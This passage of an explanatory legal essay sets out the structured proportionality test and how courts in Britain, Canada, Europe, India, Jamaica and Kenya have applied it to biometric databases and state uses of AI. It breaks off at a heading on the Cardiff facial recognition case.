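# Structured proportionality review as a test for deploying AI in public decisions

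## What is structured proportionality review?

Structured proportionality review is an ordered test that a state must pass to justify limiting a person's protected right, such as the right to private life or to freedom of assembly. The state has to show that it is pursuing an acceptable aim, that its measure helps to achieve that aim, that no less intrusive measure would achieve it, and that the gain is worth the harm. A measure that fails any of these steps fails the test. Courts in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Israel use some version of the test, as do the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the European Union (EU).

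The test is much older than current uses of AI, and most of the law on it concerns other matters, such as pharmacy licences, drug prosecutions and frozen bank accounts. But police forces now use AI to search crowds for wanted faces, and welfare agencies use it to select claims for fraud checks. People who object often end up before judges who apply these four steps. Some lawyers and officials also want to apply the steps before anyone switches a system on.

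### Rights that a state may limit

An interference is a state act that limits a protected right and so needs justification. Calling an act an interference doesn't mean it was unlawful. Police officers who search a house under a valid warrant interfere with the occupier's private life, usually lawfully. Judges therefore ask separately whether the state has limited a right and whether it had good enough reasons. The person complaining has to establish the limit, and the state then has to justify it.

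A few rights can never be limited. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the 1950 treaty that the European Court of Human Rights enforces, no state may torture anyone, however good its reasons. Most rights can be limited, because the people who hold them live alongside others who also have rights and need protection. An unlimited right to private life would stop the police from taking a murder suspect's fingerprints. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *R. v. Oakes* (1986) that limits may become necessary where exercising a right would defeat "collective goals of fundamental importance".

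Drafters have written this idea into constitutions and treaties in two ways. The first clause of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms applies to every right in the Charter and allows only "reasonable limits" that the state can show to be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The European Convention attaches separate limitation clauses to particular rights, including privacy, religion, expression and assembly.

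### The steps in order

Legality is a requirement that must be met before the four steps begin. People must be able to find the rules behind a measure and foresee roughly how those rules will affect them, and the rules must prevent officials from applying them arbitrarily. *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Charter's limitation clause, explains that a binding, published policy can meet this requirement, but internal guidelines for officials cannot. It adds that judges rarely find a provision too vague to count as law.

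For the four steps, British judges start from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the UK Treasury had barred the British financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it believed the bank's services helped Iran's nuclear programme, and the bank sued. Lord Sumption, who wrote for the majority of the UK Supreme Court, reduced the law to four questions, and his colleague Lord Reed set out a slightly fuller version. Put together, the two versions run as follows.

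1. *Legitimate aim.* Is the objective "sufficiently important to justify the limitation of a fundamental right"? A legitimate aim is a purpose the law accepts as a reason for limiting the right.
2. *Suitability.* Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective? It need only contribute to the aim; it need not achieve it alone.
3. *Necessity.* Could the state have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective"?
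4. *Balancing.* Given the answers so far and the severity of the consequences, has the state struck "a fair balance" between the individual's rights and the interests of the community? Lawyers also call this step proportionality in the strict sense.

In the necessity step of Lord Reed's version, the phrase "unacceptably compromising" lets a court accept some loss of effect in return for a smaller intrusion. If a milder alternative had to work exactly as well as the state's choice, almost every alternative would fail, because the harsher measure nearly always achieves a little more. The court must still judge how much loss is too much.

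The other phrase belongs to balancing, the last step. Lord Reed would weigh the harm to the right against the importance of the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". Preventing terrorism matters enormously, but a measure that would prevent very little of it has little benefit to weigh against the harm. A government therefore cannot justify a measure at this step just by pointing to how serious the problem is.

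The last step, balancing, can rule out a measure that has passed the other three. Suppose a city punished a single parking offence with a lifetime driving ban. The aim is acceptable, the ban would surely deter, and no milder penalty would deter as well. But the harm is out of all proportion to the benefit of orderly parking, and only the balancing step takes this into account. Critics doubt that judges can weigh such different things against each other at all.

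Judges who agree on the questions can still disagree on the answers. As the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) records, Bank Mellat won on the substance by five votes to four, with Lord Reed among the four. The majority thought it arbitrary to single out one bank when other Iranian banks posed the same kind of risk, while the minority would have left that choice to the Treasury. The bank also won, by six to three, on the separate ground that the Treasury had given it no notice of the order and so no chance to argue against it.

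### From Prussian police law to the rest of the world

Vlad Perju, a legal scholar, traces the method to the administrative law of nineteenth-century Prussia. The Prussian code of 1794 let the police take the "necessary" measures to keep public order, and administrative judges came to read that word as a limit on police power. The police could not close a shop, for example, if a warning would end the danger. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later gave the idea its best-known form when he said that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannon.

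After the Second World War the idea moved from police law into constitutional law, where it bound legislators too. In the Pharmacy judgment, an early landmark, the German Federal Constitutional Court (1958) struck down a Bavarian rule that let the authorities refuse a new pharmacy if they saw no public need for it. The court ranked the ways of regulating a profession by how much they interfere with it. Rules on how people do the work interfere least. Required qualifications, which an applicant can earn, interfere more, and quotas interfere most because they shut out even the best-qualified applicant. The necessity step already required evidence, because legislators had to start at the lowest level and could move to the next only if they showed it was highly probable that the previous one could not deal with the danger.

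The version that English-speaking courts know best comes from Canada. Mr Oakes was charged with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking, an offence that carried a possible life sentence. Once the prosecution had proved possession, the statute required the court to presume that purpose unless the accused disproved it. The judges had no doubt that this violated the presumption of innocence, and then asked whether the state could justify it. Chief Justice Dickson required a sufficiently important objective and then a proportionality test with three parts: the means must be rationally connected to the objective, they must impair the right "as little as possible", and their effects must be proportionate to the objective. These four requirements match the steps above.

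Curbing the drug trade was plainly important enough. The statute failed the rational connection test because possessing a very small quantity of a drug is no reason to infer an intent to sell it. The Supreme Court of Canada therefore did not consider the remaining parts of the test.

According to the Department of Justice Canada, a legal presumption now passes the rational connection stage if it is a logical way to reach the legislators' goal. Courts consider whether the inference behind it makes sense at the last stage. A court today could therefore find the same flaw in the same statute but at a different stage, which is a reason to read what judges say about a measure as well as the name of the stage at which it failed.

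Stone Sweet and Mathews, in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, trace the method from Germany across Europe, to Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel, and into treaty bodies such as the World Trade Organization. By contrast, the United States has no limitation clause in its Bill of Rights, and its courts sort cases into fixed levels of scrutiny, though Stone Sweet and Mathews consider proportionality similar to the most demanding level, "strict scrutiny".

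### How the versions differ

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", pursue one of the listed aims, which include national security and the prevention of crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights reads the last phrase as requiring a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons, and a measure proportionate to its aim. It often merges necessity and balancing into one inquiry into whether the state has struck a fair balance. The existence of a milder alternative is then one consideration among several, so officials who have to redesign the measure cannot always tell whether the state lost because it overlooked that alternative or because the harm was too great in any event.

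The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, and its court is stricter about privacy. A limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, be necessary, genuinely serve a general interest, and respect the "essence" of the right, a core that no public benefit can justify removing. For serious interferences with privacy and personal data, the Court of Justice allows only what is strictly necessary. It used that standard in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) to strike down an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to store records of practically everyone's communications. In such cases, the court focuses on how tightly legislators have limited whose data a measure covers, how long it is kept, and who may see it.

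Canadian courts have loosened two of the steps since *Oakes*. For rational connection, the government only has to show that it is reasonable to suppose the limit may further the goal, which the Supreme Court has called "not particularly onerous". For necessity, which Canadians call minimal impairment, the measure has to fall within a range of reasonable options. The government does not have to adopt a less effective alternative, but it must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". Balancing remains in the test and judges insist on its importance, but by the Department of Justice Canada's count, current to December 2024, only one measure has passed every other step in the Supreme Court and failed at balancing. That measure, in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), imposed retrospective restrictions on people convicted of sexual offences against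 children.

### Who must justify what

The state bears the burden of justifying a limit on a right. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada based this rule on the word "demonstrably" and on the structure of the Charter, which treats rights as the rule and limits as the exception. The state must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, but judges must apply that standard rigorously. The evidence should be "cogent and persuasive", and the court will need to know what other measures were available to the legislators when they decided.

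The federal government's advice to its own lawyers shows what this means in practice. Departments should document their purpose while developing a policy, because judges look at the purpose the state had when it adopted the measure and will not accept a better one offered later. Saving money or administrative effort has not traditionally been a sufficient purpose on its own, although in 2004 the Supreme Court accepted a genuine fiscal crisis. The government has to produce scientific evidence where it exists. Where the evidence is inconclusive or could not have been gathered, reason and logic may be enough. The government should also be ready to explain why it did not choose less restrictive options, and judges may look at how other jurisdictions handle the same problem.

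Deference is the freedom a court leaves the state to make its own judgments. The European Court of Human Rights calls this the margin of appreciation, and has a particular reason to allow it, since its international judges review the choices of dozens of national governments. National courts also defer, and the UK Supreme Court was divided over how far they should do so in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Foreign Secretary froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen. The government accepted that this interfered with his rights. The judges applied the four stages from *Bank Mellat*, as described in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025).

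All five judges agreed that a court must decide for itself whether the state has violated a right, not just whether the minister behaved sensibly. The majority held that the weight a court should give the government's view depends on the importance of the right, the degree of interference, and how well placed judges are to assess the interests at stake. Ministers know more than judges about foreign relations, so the majority gave them a wide margin of judgment. To pass the suitability test, a sanction only had to make a plausible contribution to the combined effect of all the sanctions.

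Lord Leggatt dissented. He accepted the aim but found no rational connection between it and freezing this man's assets. He also objected to deference on the last step. A minister may know better than a judge what puts pressure on Moscow, but in his view the minister has no special competence to say whether the state has treated one person fairly, and judges who defer on that question abdicate their responsibility. The distinction seems sound, and it applies in other fields. A police force may well know best where robberies happen, but it has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a passer-by should have to tolerate.

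Deference also depends on the subject matter. Canadian judges defer more when legislators have weighed conflicting social science or allocated scarce resources, and generally defer little in criminal law, where the government is "the singular antagonist of the individual". Under that approach, a welfare agency could expect more deference than a police force using similar software.

### Cameras in a school corridor

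A hypothetical example without AI shows how the steps fit together. A state secondary school has 600 pupils, and its staff record twelve assaults in one term. Nine happen in the same corridor, eight of them during breaks, which take up one hour of the seven-hour day. The head teacher proposes cameras that would record the corridor all day.

The cameras would film identifiable children who have no choice about walking past, and the school would keep the footage. This interferes with the children's private life, and the school must justify it because it is a public body. The first test is legality, which requires a legal power to film and a published rule on who may watch the footage, for what purposes, and when staff must delete it. If the head installed the cameras and settled these matters as they arose, the plan would fail this test, whatever its merits.

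Protecting pupils from violence is a legitimate aim, but "having a record of the corridor" is not, because it only describes the means. The head also could not install the cameras to check on teachers' punctuality and then cite the assaults once parents complained. The plan easily meets the suitability test, because most of the assaults happen where the cameras would point, and a recording may deter some pupils and identify others. If all twelve assaults had taken place in the toilets, the plan would have failed this test.

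Necessity is harder, because cameras that ran only during breaks would cover eight of the nine corridor assaults with one seventh of the recording. If an alternative must serve the aim just as well, the all-day plan passes, because the break-time version misses one assault a term. On Lord Reed's wording, a court would probably accept that loss and reject all-day recording. The school would also have to explain why a teacher could not stand in the corridor for that hour of breaks, especially since a teacher, unlike a camera, can stop a fight. A court might defer to the head on staffing, but it would expect some evidence that she had looked into it.

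Suppose she had, but no one was free, and the school now proposes break-time cameras with footage deleted after a week. The judges would weigh filming 600 children for an hour a day against the assaults the cameras are likely to prevent, which will be fewer than eight. Many courts would approve. If the term's record had shown one shoving match and no injuries, the cameras and the alternatives would be the same, but the gain would be tiny and the plan could well fail at balancing.

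### Three uses of AI

The court cases on AI and automated systems fall roughly into three groups, according to what the state uses the software for.

One is identifying people. Software can turn a face, fingerprint or iris into a biometric template, a numerical description that a computer can compare with others. Police may keep templates in a database and search it after a crime. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of people the system searches for. If the school's cameras did this, they would log by name every child who used the corridor, and the interference would be far more serious even though the cameras filmed the same area. The software would also produce false alerts, which report a match for someone who is not the person sought.

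Another is risk scoring, which ranks people or claims by a predicted chance of fraud, crime or another outcome, usually so that officials can decide whom to investigate. Its structure is close to that of the presumption in *Oakes*, because officials infer something they do not know about a person from something they do know. The inference may hold for the group but be badly wrong for the individual, just as possessing drugs may go with trafficking in general but be no evidence that someone carrying a very small amount is a trafficker.

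The last group covers making or drafting decisions about people. A program may refuse a permit or stop a benefit by itself, or it may draft a decision that an official reads and signs. In either case, the state has to justify the outcome for the person concerned, with reasons that someone in the office held and can defend. An official who signs a drafted refusal without knowing why the software recommended it is poorly placed to explain to a judge why no milder measure would have worked.

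## How have courts applied the steps to biometric databases?

Courts applied the four steps to databases of fingerprints, DNA and iris scans years before they considered live facial recognition. Several states built similar systems, and their courts reached different results, so comparing the cases shows which parts of the test decide the outcome.

A biometric database can serve two functions. *Verification* compares one person with one record, as when software checks a pensioner's finger against the print stored under her number. *Identification* compares one person with every record, as when detectives search for the owner of a print left on a broken window. A state can verify people without a central database by putting the print on a card that the holder keeps. Identification needs a central database, and once officials have one, they can search it for new purposes.

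### DNA from people never convicted

In January 2001 police in Sheffield arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known in the case as S., for attempted robbery and took his fingerprints and a DNA sample. A court acquitted him in June. In March the police arrested Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner and took samples from him too. The couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Both S. and Marper asked the police to destroy the material, and the police refused. A 2001 change to the law let forces in England and Wales keep fingerprints, DNA samples and digital DNA profiles indefinitely after an acquittal.

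In the House of Lords, then the highest British court, Lord Steyn doubted that keeping biometric data from people who had not been convicted interfered with private life at all, because a stored profile affects no one unless it matches a trace from a crime. He also rejected the milder alternative of deciding case by case whose data to keep. He adopted a colleague's argument that if the police kept only the profiles of acquitted people whom they still suspected, those people could rightly complain of stigma, whereas keeping everyone's would not mark anyone as a suspect.

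In *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), all seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber disagreed with the House of Lords and held that storing biometric data interfered with the right to private life whether or not anyone ever used the data. They left open whether the statute was precise enough to meet the legality requirement. They accepted that keeping the data had a legitimate aim, but noted that this aim differed from the reason for collecting it. The police take a suspect's DNA to connect that person with a particular crime, but they keep it to help identify future offenders.

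The government reported that by September 2005 the database held 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law. Of these, 8,251 had matched traces from crime scenes, in connection with 13,079 offences that included 109 murders and 116 rapes. But nobody had counted the convictions that depended on keeping these profiles. The government also described eighteen successful investigations. In ten, the suspect's profile had matched a trace from an earlier crime, and the police could have found that match by searching once and then deleting the profile. In four others, profiles from unconvicted suspects matched evidence from rapes up to two years later, so a time limit of a few years would have preserved these successes too.

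The judges still accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime, which satisfied the suitability step. The scheme failed because of its "blanket and indiscriminate nature". The police could keep data indefinitely from a person of any age arrested for almost any offence, and no independent body reviewed whether they should. Within the Council of Europe, the organisation of states behind the Convention, only England, Wales and Northern Ireland had such a rule. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and then for three years, which a judge could extend by two.

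That near-consensus narrowed the margin of appreciation. The United Kingdom had argued that other countries' rules mattered little because it was ahead of them in using DNA. The judges replied that a state claiming a pioneer role bears "special responsibility for striking the right balance". They disagreed with the British judges about stigma, because the police were treating acquitted people like convicts. They also pointed out that the police had to destroy a volunteer's data on request, although that data was just as useful for enlarging the database.

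The judges merged necessity into the question of fair balance, so they told the government that its rule went too far without saying what retention period would be acceptable. Parliament eventually moved close to the Scottish rule. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, the police must normally delete the profiles of people who have not been convicted. However, they may keep the profiles of people charged with serious offences, and sometimes of people only arrested for them, for three years, with a possible two-year extension. The government deleted more than a million profiles as a result of the Act.

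The Act still lets the police keep the profile of any adult convicted of a recordable offence indefinitely. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a similar practice in Northern Ireland, where the police had kept a drink-driver's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph with no time limit. The court took into account that the police could run facial recognition on the photograph, an improvement in software that had made the old picture more intrusive.

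### India's dispute over one record for each resident

Unlike the database in *S. and Marper*, which held records of people whom the police had once suspected, India's national identity system, Aadhaar, covers almost everyone. A resident gives ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph and receives a twelve-digit number. A public body, the Unique Identification Authority of India, keeps the biometric data in a central repository. By 2018 more than a billion people had enrolled. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 let the government require people to prove their identity through the system before they received subsidised grain or other publicly funded benefits. The Act's stated aim was to stop middlemen and people with several identities from taking money meant for the poor.

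In 2017, nine judges of the Indian Supreme Court held that the constitution protects privacy. In *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2018), five judges divided four to one on whether Aadhaar was a justified limit on that right. Justice Sikri wrote the main opinion for three judges, Justice Bhushan largely agreed in a separate opinion, and Justice Chandrachud dissented.

No judge doubted that getting welfare to the right people was a legitimate aim. The majority also described it as securing food, and therefore dignity, for poor people, so they saw a fundamental right on both sides of the case. This made the later balancing much easier for the government. On suitability, the majority reasoned that checking each new applicant's biometrics against everyone else's makes it hard for one person to hold two numbers. The petitioners answered that much of the loss had other causes. For example, fingerprints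 cannot prevent a shopkeeper from giving a customer with a genuine identity four kilograms of grain and recording five.

The judges disagreed most sharply over necessity. The majority, which took its method of comparing alternatives from a legal scholar, found no less intrusive measure that would achieve the same purpose, and observed that the petitioners could not name one when the court asked. Justice Chandrachud thought the burden belonged to the state, because it had chosen the measure, held the information about welfare fraud, and knew what else it had considered. In his view, it had not shown that less intrusive measures would have failed. His position matches *Oakes* and seems the better one, since a petitioner who depends on grain rations is in no position to design an alternative identification system for more than a billion people.

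At the balancing step, the majority thought the state collected little data and protected it adequately. The majority also considered people whose fingerprints the scanner could not match, many of whom were old or had prints worn down by manual work. It took the failure rate to be 0.232 per cent and held that abandoning the scheme would harm the far larger number for whom it worked. Even at that rate, 232,000 people in every hundred million would fail the check. India's official Economic Survey for 2016–17 had reported estimated failure rates of 49 per cent in the state of Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan. Those estimates cover particular places and times, so they don't directly contradict the national figure, but so wide a gap needed explaining before anyone used either number in the balancing.

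Justice Chandrachud gave exclusion much more weight. He held that a person's entitlement to food could not depend on whether a probabilistic match succeeded, and that the Aadhaar number could let officials connect records from separate parts of someone's life. He would have struck down the whole Act, partly because the government had wrongly passed it as a money bill, which does not need the upper house's consent.

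The majority found that the database passed the test for some purposes but not others. It upheld the link to income tax but struck down the rule that made people link the number to their bank accounts. The government had defended this as a measure against money laundering, but the rule treated every account holder as a suspect, and the state had not explained why existing identity checks were insufficient. The majority also rejected compulsory linking of mobile phones because it had no legal basis, removed the provision that let private companies demand the number under a contract, and cut how long the authority could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months.

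Parliament amended the law in 2019 to let banks and telephone companies accept Aadhaar when a customer offers it voluntarily. In 2021 the court refused to review its judgment, again by four to one with Justice Chandrachud dissenting. Another bench had meanwhile doubted the judgment's reasoning on the money bill and referred that question to a larger bench. Parliament passed a data protection statute in 2023, five years after the judges had relied on the prospect of one. In January 2025 the government issued rules that allow private bodies to apply for permission to check identities through Aadhaar for purposes such as innovation and easier access to services. Much of what the majority struck down has thus returned, subject to consent and official approval.

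### Compulsory registration in Jamaica

Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 required citizens and residents to register and give biometric data for a central database, and made refusing an offence. The government wanted a reliable way to identify people, which it said would improve public services and reduce fraud, corruption and crime. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, challenged the Act.

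Three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica decided *Robinson v. Attorney General* in April 2019, months after the Indian ruling. Chief Justice Sykes found Justice Chandrachud's opinion the more persuasive of the two Indian opinions, partly because Jamaica's charter of rights, like Canada's, requires the state to show that a limit on a right is "demonstrably justified". The judges accepted that a state may want reliable identification, but found that the government had not shown why this required forcing everyone to hand over biometric data under threat of prosecution. They were also unconvinced that the expected gains outweighed people's loss of control over their bodies and information, or the risk that officials would misuse a central database.

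The court struck down the whole Act because so many of its provisions relied on compulsion that the judges thought the rest would be unworkable without them. They also held that the Act violated the right to equality by treating Jamaicans worse than visiting foreigners, who could use public services without a number.

The government did not appeal, and in 2021 parliament replaced the Act with one that makes registration voluntary and has a narrower list of biometric data. The new Act is perhaps the best evidence that the judges were right about necessity, because the government went on pursuing the same aim by milder means, which its lawyers had not ruled out in court. A voluntary scheme can still become compulsory in practice if banks and public offices stop accepting other identification.

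### Huduma Namba and Maisha Namba

Kenya's scheme fell between the Indian and Jamaican ones. Its National Integrated Identity Management Scheme, a central biometric register of citizens and residents, was meant to give each person a number, the Huduma Namba, for using public services. Parliament created it through an omnibus amendment act at the end of 2018. In April 2019, a court issued an interim order that registration could not be mandatory. The government then reported collecting the data of 36 million people in two months.

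Kenya's High Court gave its main ruling on 30 January 2020. Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* quotes the key paragraphs, which show that the judges examined the scheme one type of data at a time. Privacy International is a campaign group that supplied an expert witness for the petitioners, so its view of what counts as a win is that of a participant in the case.

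The Kenyan court struck down the power to collect DNA and GPS coordinates as "intrusive and unnecessary" for identifying people. DNA also reveals information about relatives, and coordinates can help someone track a person's movements. The government had told the court that it would not collect either and lacked the capacity to do so. The judges thought this made no difference, because a later government could use the power if it remained in law. A state defending an AI system may offer a similar assurance that it will leave an intrusive function switched off, but under the court's reasoning the law itself would have to prohibit the function.

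The judges allowed the other biometrics, reasoning that the system could provide trustworthy information about a person's identity only if it stored that person's characteristics. The Indian constitutional lawyer Gautam Bhatia objected that this is circular because it treats having a biometric identification system as the system's purpose. If the purpose had been, for example, to pay benefits to the right people, the court would have had to ask whether giving each person a card with their fingerprint on it would be enough.

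The court accepted that people without documents or with poor fingerprints might lose access to services, but held that this risk was not a sufficient reason to strike the scheme down and called for rules to address it. It barred the government from proceeding until it had "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework", and added that passing a data protection law was not enough without enforcement. This order therefore rested on legality, while the ruling on DNA and coordinates rested mainly on necessity.

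Soon afterwards the government announced it had begun producing the cards. It issued regulations in 2020 and launched them that November. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional research group, and the law professor Yash Pal Ghai went back to the High Court, which ruled in October 2021 that the state had skipped the impact assessment required by the Data Protection Act 2019. An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before deployment, of a system's effects on rights or data protection. The government argued that it had collected the data before the Act came into force. Justice Ngaah held that the duty applied anyway, quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered an assessment. He did not have to decide whether the scheme was proportionate.

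William Ruto's government, elected in 2022, dropped the Huduma Namba and in 2023 introduced the Maisha Namba, a lifelong number assigned at birth, along with a new chip card. Campaigners sued again, with the same complaint of a missing impact assessment. High Court judges suspended the programme in December 2023 and July 2024 but lifted the suspension each time, and the government continued issuing cards. The Kenyan litigation has repeatedly forced the state to write rules and assessments, but the courts have not yet thoroughly answered whether Kenya needs a central register.

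### Two fingerprints on a European identity card

The EU case, *C-61/22*, concerned biometric data stored on a card that the holder keeps. A 2019 EU regulation required member states to store a facial image and two complete fingerprints on the chip of every identity card. A German citizen asked the city of Wiesbaden for a card without the fingerprints and, when the city refused, sued with the support of the campaign group Digitalcourage. The local court doubted that the rule was valid and referred the case to the Court of Justice.

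The Wiesbaden Administrative Court had serious grounds to doubt the requirement to store fingerprints in identity cards, according to *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment*, a set of extracts from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The requirement could affect 370 million of the EU's 440 million citizens. Authorities had detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and the number was falling. The requirement also went further than the rule for passports, which the EU Court of Justice had upheld in 2013, because many people have to hold an identity document whether or not they travel. Germans over sixteen who have neither card nor passport risk a fine of up to 5,000 euros, according to heise's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court*.

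The ECJ took the steps in order when it reviewed the duty to include fingerprints in identity cards. The regulation defined the duty clearly, so it met the legality requirement. Fingerprints alone give no overview of someone's private life, so the duty left the essence of the right intact. *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards* (Pingen, 2024) lists the aims as preventing forged cards and identity theft and letting different countries' verification systems work together. The court accepted these aims and held that fingerprints served them.

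On necessity, the court had to ask whether other means less harmful to rights could reasonably have achieved the aims "in an equally effective manner". The judges rejected a card with only the facial image because faces change, which makes a face alone a less effective means of identification than a face and two fingerprints together. Their press release, *The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints* (2024), lists ageing, lifestyle, illness and plastic or reconstructive surgery as causes. Storing only selected points of each print would reveal less if someone copied the chip, but the judges held that it would give a weaker guarantee and that countries whose scanners use different points could not read one another's cards.

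Because an alternative had to be "equally effective", the judges could reject a slightly weaker one without estimating how many impostors a face-only card would let through. Lord Reed's wording in *Bank Mellat* would have required that estimate, and with fewer than 40,000 detected forgeries in five years, the answer might have been different. The court dealt with the small number by holding that legislators need not wait for a risk to grow before they act against it.

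At the balancing step, the judges accepted that fingerprints are sensitive and that the duty to give them affected a great many people. They weighed this against the safeguards in the regulation. Only authorised staff may take the prints, and the issuing authority must delete its own copy within 90 days. Children under six and people who physically cannot give prints are exempt, and member states may also exempt children under twelve. The regulation does not itself authorise a central database. In *ECJ ruling*, Digitalcourage objected to the temporary local copies and to the uses that national law might allow. These objections concern what might happen to data outside the card, which the judges left largely to other rules.

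The court nevertheless declared the regulation invalid because the EU had adopted it by the ordinary legislative procedure, when the treaty required unanimity among the governments in the Council. To avoid leaving people without secure cards, it kept the rules in force until 31 December 2026 at the latest. The Wiesbaden court, bound by the ruling on fundamental rights, dismissed the claim in December 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) then re-enacted the scheme on the correct legal basis. The European Parliament, which the Council only had to consult, had voted in favour by 377 to 279, with 16 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Strengthening the security of identity cards of Union citizens*.

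In March 2026, two years after upholding fingerprints on identity cards for hundreds of millions of people, the Court of Justice was stricter about a much smaller group, police suspects. A man in France had refused to let the police take his fingerprints and photograph. According to a summary by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, French judges asked whether police could systematically collect these from every suspect without giving reasons in each case. The court held that collection must be specifically necessary and cannot be automatic (Mazzantini, 2026). The difference makes sense because a print on an identity card helps confirm its holder's identity, while a print in a police file helps officers search for her. The police therefore need a reason that concerns the particular person.

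### Why similar systems fared differently

Some of the difference comes from design. Europe's cards leave the data with the holder, while Aadhaar and the Jamaican scheme relied on a central database. But design cannot explain all of it, because the Indian majority and Justice Chandrachud set up the questions differently and reached opposite results on the same system and evidence.

Every court in these cases accepted the state's aim, but the way judges describe the aim determines which alternatives they compare later. The Kenyan judges described it as trustworthy identification through stored characteristics, which ruled out any system that didn't store them. The EU judges included the ability of different countries' systems to work together, which counted against storing partial prints. The Indian majority tied its approval to welfare, so the requirement to link bank accounts to the database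 needed a separate justification, which the majority did not find. Officials who want an honest test should therefore describe the aim without mentioning the technology.

The courts also demanded different amounts of evidence. The Strasbourg judges examined the British figures closely and asked which successes depended on unlimited retention. The Jamaican judges required the government to prove that compulsion was necessary. The Indian majority relied heavily on the government's account of welfare fraud and of its own system's accuracy, and the EU judges allowed legislators to act on a risk despite little statistical evidence of it. The test has no rule about how much evidence is enough, so a state can pass in one court with evidence that would fail in another.

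Building on the Indian privacy ruling of 2017, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a benefit which depends on an inference about someone should count in the balance only as far as evidence supports the inference. Their examples come from hiring, medicine and legal assistance, but the idea fits Aadhaar well. When a scanner fails to match a finger, officials may infer that the person is an impostor. Suppose, for illustration, that scanners turn away 1,000 people and 900 of them are entitled to their grain. Only the rations refused to the other 100 are a saving, and the 900 wrongful refusals are harms, although a ministry's accounts would show all 1,000 as money saved.

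Much of the remaining difference between the rulings comes from how far each court deferred to the government. The Indian majority was reluctant to second-guess a vast welfare programme that was already running, and the EU judges gave legislators room to anticipate fraud. In *S. and Marper*, the court allowed less discretion because almost every other European state had managed with less data retention. Jamaica's judges had no comparable consensus to rely on, but they read their charter as giving the government little benefit of the doubt. Timing probably matters too. Jamaica's court ruled before mass enrolment, when striking down the Act would have disrupted little, whereas hundreds of millions of people already depended on the Indian system for benefits. If that is right, a government can improve its chances at the necessity and balancing steps by building quickly, which is a serious weakness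 when courts apply the test only after deployment.

All five governments kept biometric identification after their cases, but with narrower powers, more rules or a corrected legal basis. The table shows how the judges answered at each step. It leaves out the 2021 Kenyan ruling, which was based on the missing impact assessment.

| Case | Aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balancing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
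| *S. and Marper* (2008) | Accepted: detecting and preventing crime | Accepted, despite incomplete figures | Merged into balancing | Failed: blanket retention without a time limit | Violation of private life |
| Aadhaar, majority (2018) | Accepted: getting welfare to the right people | Accepted | Passed for welfare: petitioners named no alternative | Passed for welfare, failed for bank accounts | Largely upheld |
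| Aadhaar, dissent (2018) | Accepted | Not the deciding step | Failed: state had not ruled out milder means | Failed: exclusion and profiling | Would have struck down the whole Act |
| *Robinson* (2019) | Reliable identification accepted as a goal | Not the deciding step | Failed: no proof that compulsion was needed | Failed: gains did not outweigh intrusion and risk of misuse | Whole Act struck down |
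| Huduma Namba (2020) | Accepted: trustworthy identification | Accepted for fingerprints and similar data | Failed for DNA and GPS coordinates | Risk of exclusion not enough to strike down the scheme | DNA and GPS powers struck down, rollout halted until rules existed |
| *C-61/22* (2024) | Accepted: preventing forgery and identity theft, cross-border checks | Accepted | Passed: facial image alone less effective | Passed, given the safeguards | Fingerprints upheld, regulation invalid for its legal basis |

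## Must clear rules exist before the four steps begin?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, clear rules must exist before the four steps begin. A state that fails this requirement of legality loses before judges consider whether its measure was worthwhile. British judges have worked out what the requirement means for AI mainly in two cases about live facial recognition, one from Cardiff and one from London.

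As in Canada, a published policy can be enough if it limits the choices of the officers who apply it. Under Lord Sumption's test, from a 2019 case about criminal records, a power fails if it is so broad that its scope depends on "the will of those who apply it". A wide power can pass if stated principles govern its use. Judges also expect more precise rules for more intrusive measures.

Legality comes first because the later steps depend on it. If officers may add anyone to a watchlist for any reason, nobody can check afterwards whether they needed to add a particular person, because there is no rule to compare the decision with. Lord Reed made this point in 2014, saying that the law must contain safeguards that let a court examine proportionality properly. Legality is also a yes-or-no question of whether rules constrain a power. Lord Sumption left the question of how much power is too much,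 which is a matter of degree, to the proportionality test.

### Bridges and the Cardiff cameras

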